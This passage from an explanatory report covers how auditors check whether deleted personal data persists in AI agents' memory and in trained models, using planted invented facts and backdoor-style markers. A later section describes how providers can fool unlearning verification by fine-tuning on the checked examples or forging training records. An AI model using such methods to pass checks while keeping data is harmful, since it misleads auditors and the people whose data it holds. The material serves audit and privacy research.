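NIST's guidelines on media sanitisation, SP 800-88, describe methods of clearing, purging and destroying storage media and recommend verifying the result. Their sample certificate records the device's serial number, the method, the tool and the person responsible. This works well for a disk that the office owns, but it is little help in checking for a summary that repeats a deleted message, because the disk holding the summary is still in use.

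Search results are not reliable evidence of deletion either. In *Beyond Output Filtering*, Culatana and Li (2026) examined the search library FAISS after deleting 70% of the embeddings in an index. The deleted embeddings no longer appeared in the results, but FAISS still compared the query with deleted embeddings in all 100 searches they audited. Their system, TSD-Audit, checks that an item hasn't been deleted before comparing it, and lists the items it compared in each search. An outside verifier can check this list against the deletions, but the list doesn't show what remains on the disk.

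An auditor can test an agent's behaviour by planting invented facts. The auditor might pose as an applicant, tell the agent about a fictional brother with an unusual job, use the system normally for a while and then request deletion. The auditor then questions the agent and searches its stores. A second invented applicant who never mentioned the brother can serve as a comparison, as in AfterDeleteBench. The EDPB found that some organisations already test their staff in a similar way, by sending them fake erasure requests.

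The number of planted facts needed for a check depends on how often deletion fails. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) reports that deleting only the original record left the information recoverable from a summary about 20% of the time, roughly as often as when nothing was deleted. At that rate, the chance that *n* planted facts reveal at least one failure is 1 − 0.8^*n*, which is 20% for one fact and about 96% for 14.

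The auditor also has to check whether deleted information can be worked out from what remains. *MemCut* (2026) provides 456 invented secrets, each with clues elsewhere in the conversation. It measures whether the agent reveals a secret through its normal memory search, and separately whether the same model can work out the secret when given the surviving clues. Deleting the message that disclosed a secret reduced the first kind of recovery much more than the second. Even after a model had chosen ten more messages to delete, recovery from the clues was still 39% to 76%. An auditor who only chatted with the agent would therefore greatly underestimate how much could still be recovered.

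If a planted fact has a five-year retention period, the office would normally have to wait five years for the result. To get one sooner, it can use a test copy with a faster clock, but this doesn't test the system that holds real people's data. It could also plant cases in the real system with closing dates almost five years in the past. Either way, someone has to keep a sealed list of the invented applicants so that the office doesn't pay them benefits.

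*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* recommends testing an agent's memory, prompts, weights and learned skills separately, because a clean result for one does not show that the others are clean.

### Checking a trained model

Planted items are an old idea in research on machine unlearning. In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020) proposed that users secretly mark their own training data. For example, a user adds a private pattern to some images and labels them all "cat". A model trained on these images learns to label any image with the pattern as "cat". After asking the provider to delete the data, the user sends new images with the pattern and counts how often the model still labels them "cat".

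The user needs a cut-off because chance could make an honest provider look dishonest, or the reverse. Suppose the pattern works 80% of the time if the provider kept the data and 10% if it did not. If the user tests 30 images and concludes that the data was kept when the pattern works on at least 15, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times, whether or not the provider kept the data. In the experiments, 5% of users marked half of their data, and both error rates were below one in 1,000 with 30 queries. The test still worked when the provider used a standard defence to remove such patterns.

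Sommer and colleagues note that the test covers only one model that the provider makes available, not the provider's disks or its other models. It also works only if the provider can't recognise who is querying the model.

Later research found ways to cheat. *Really Unlearned?* (2024) describes how a provider that knows which examples a user will check can train the model a little further, so that its answers on those examples look as they would after real unlearning. This takes less work than complying. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) shows that a provider can also retrain without using the marked data directly. The hidden pattern then stops working, but the model still retains information from the data the provider promised to remove.

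An auditor can also check the training process instead of the model's answers. The provider records the weights and the data used at each step, and the auditor repeats some of the steps to see whether they lead to nearly the same weights without the deleted data. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, reports that providers can forge these records by swapping data points. The auditor has to allow small numerical differences, so a step that used the deleted item can pass as a step that used a different one. Protected hardware and cryptographic proofs make forgery harder, but according to the survey, the amount of computation they need is a significant obstacle to practical use.

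These results also matter for tests of agent memory. If the housing office's supplier can recognise the auditor's invented applicants, it can delete their data thoroughly and neglect everyone else's. The invented applicants should therefore write at ordinary times, from ordinary accounts and about ordinary problems, and only the auditor should have the list of their names.

### Who should audit, and what do they need to see?

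The office's own records and data protection staff can run the daily checks, but they depend on the people whose work they are checking. An outside auditor is more independent, although the office usually pays for the audit and defines its scope. A data protection authority has the strongest powers. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, it can demand access to all the personal data and information it needs for its work, and to an organisation's premises and equipment. But it can't visit many organisations, as the small number of formal investigations in 2025 suggests. If a supplier hosts the agent's memory, the office also needs a contract that lets auditors inspect the supplier's systems.

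Better evidence often requires more access to people's data.

| Check | What the auditor needs | Real people's data exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Schedule, list of stores, supplier contracts | Almost none |
| Disposition log | Log, closing dates, register of holds | Codes and dates |
| Random sample | Full listing of items, and the text of some | Notes about the people in the sample |
| Planted facts | An ordinary user's access | None, unless the agent leaks someone else's data |
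| Disks and backups | Files, index and backup copies | Potentially everything |

An auditor who reads 300 notes will learn about the debts and illnesses of perhaps 200 people. The office can reduce this exposure by having software check the dates and classes first. The auditor then needs to read only a small subsample to see whether the classes fit the text. For disks and backups, the auditor could supply a program that searches for the planted facts and returns nothing else. The auditor should watch the program run, since the office could otherwise run it on a cleaned copy.

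None of these methods can prove that no hidden copy exists. An employee might have exported the sister's file to a laptop before the deletion, and an auditor who doesn't know about the laptop can't search it. The office's applicants depend more on whistleblowers, investigations and fines than on technical tests to protect them from deliberate concealment. Audits are much better at finding ordinary failures, such as a clean-up job that nobody switched on.

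The auditor's own files need a deletion date too. If the auditor's working papers quote the sampled notes, those papers may become the last copy of something the office deleted on time. It is safer to record the item identifiers and results, and to destroy any extracts once the office has had a chance to dispute the findings.
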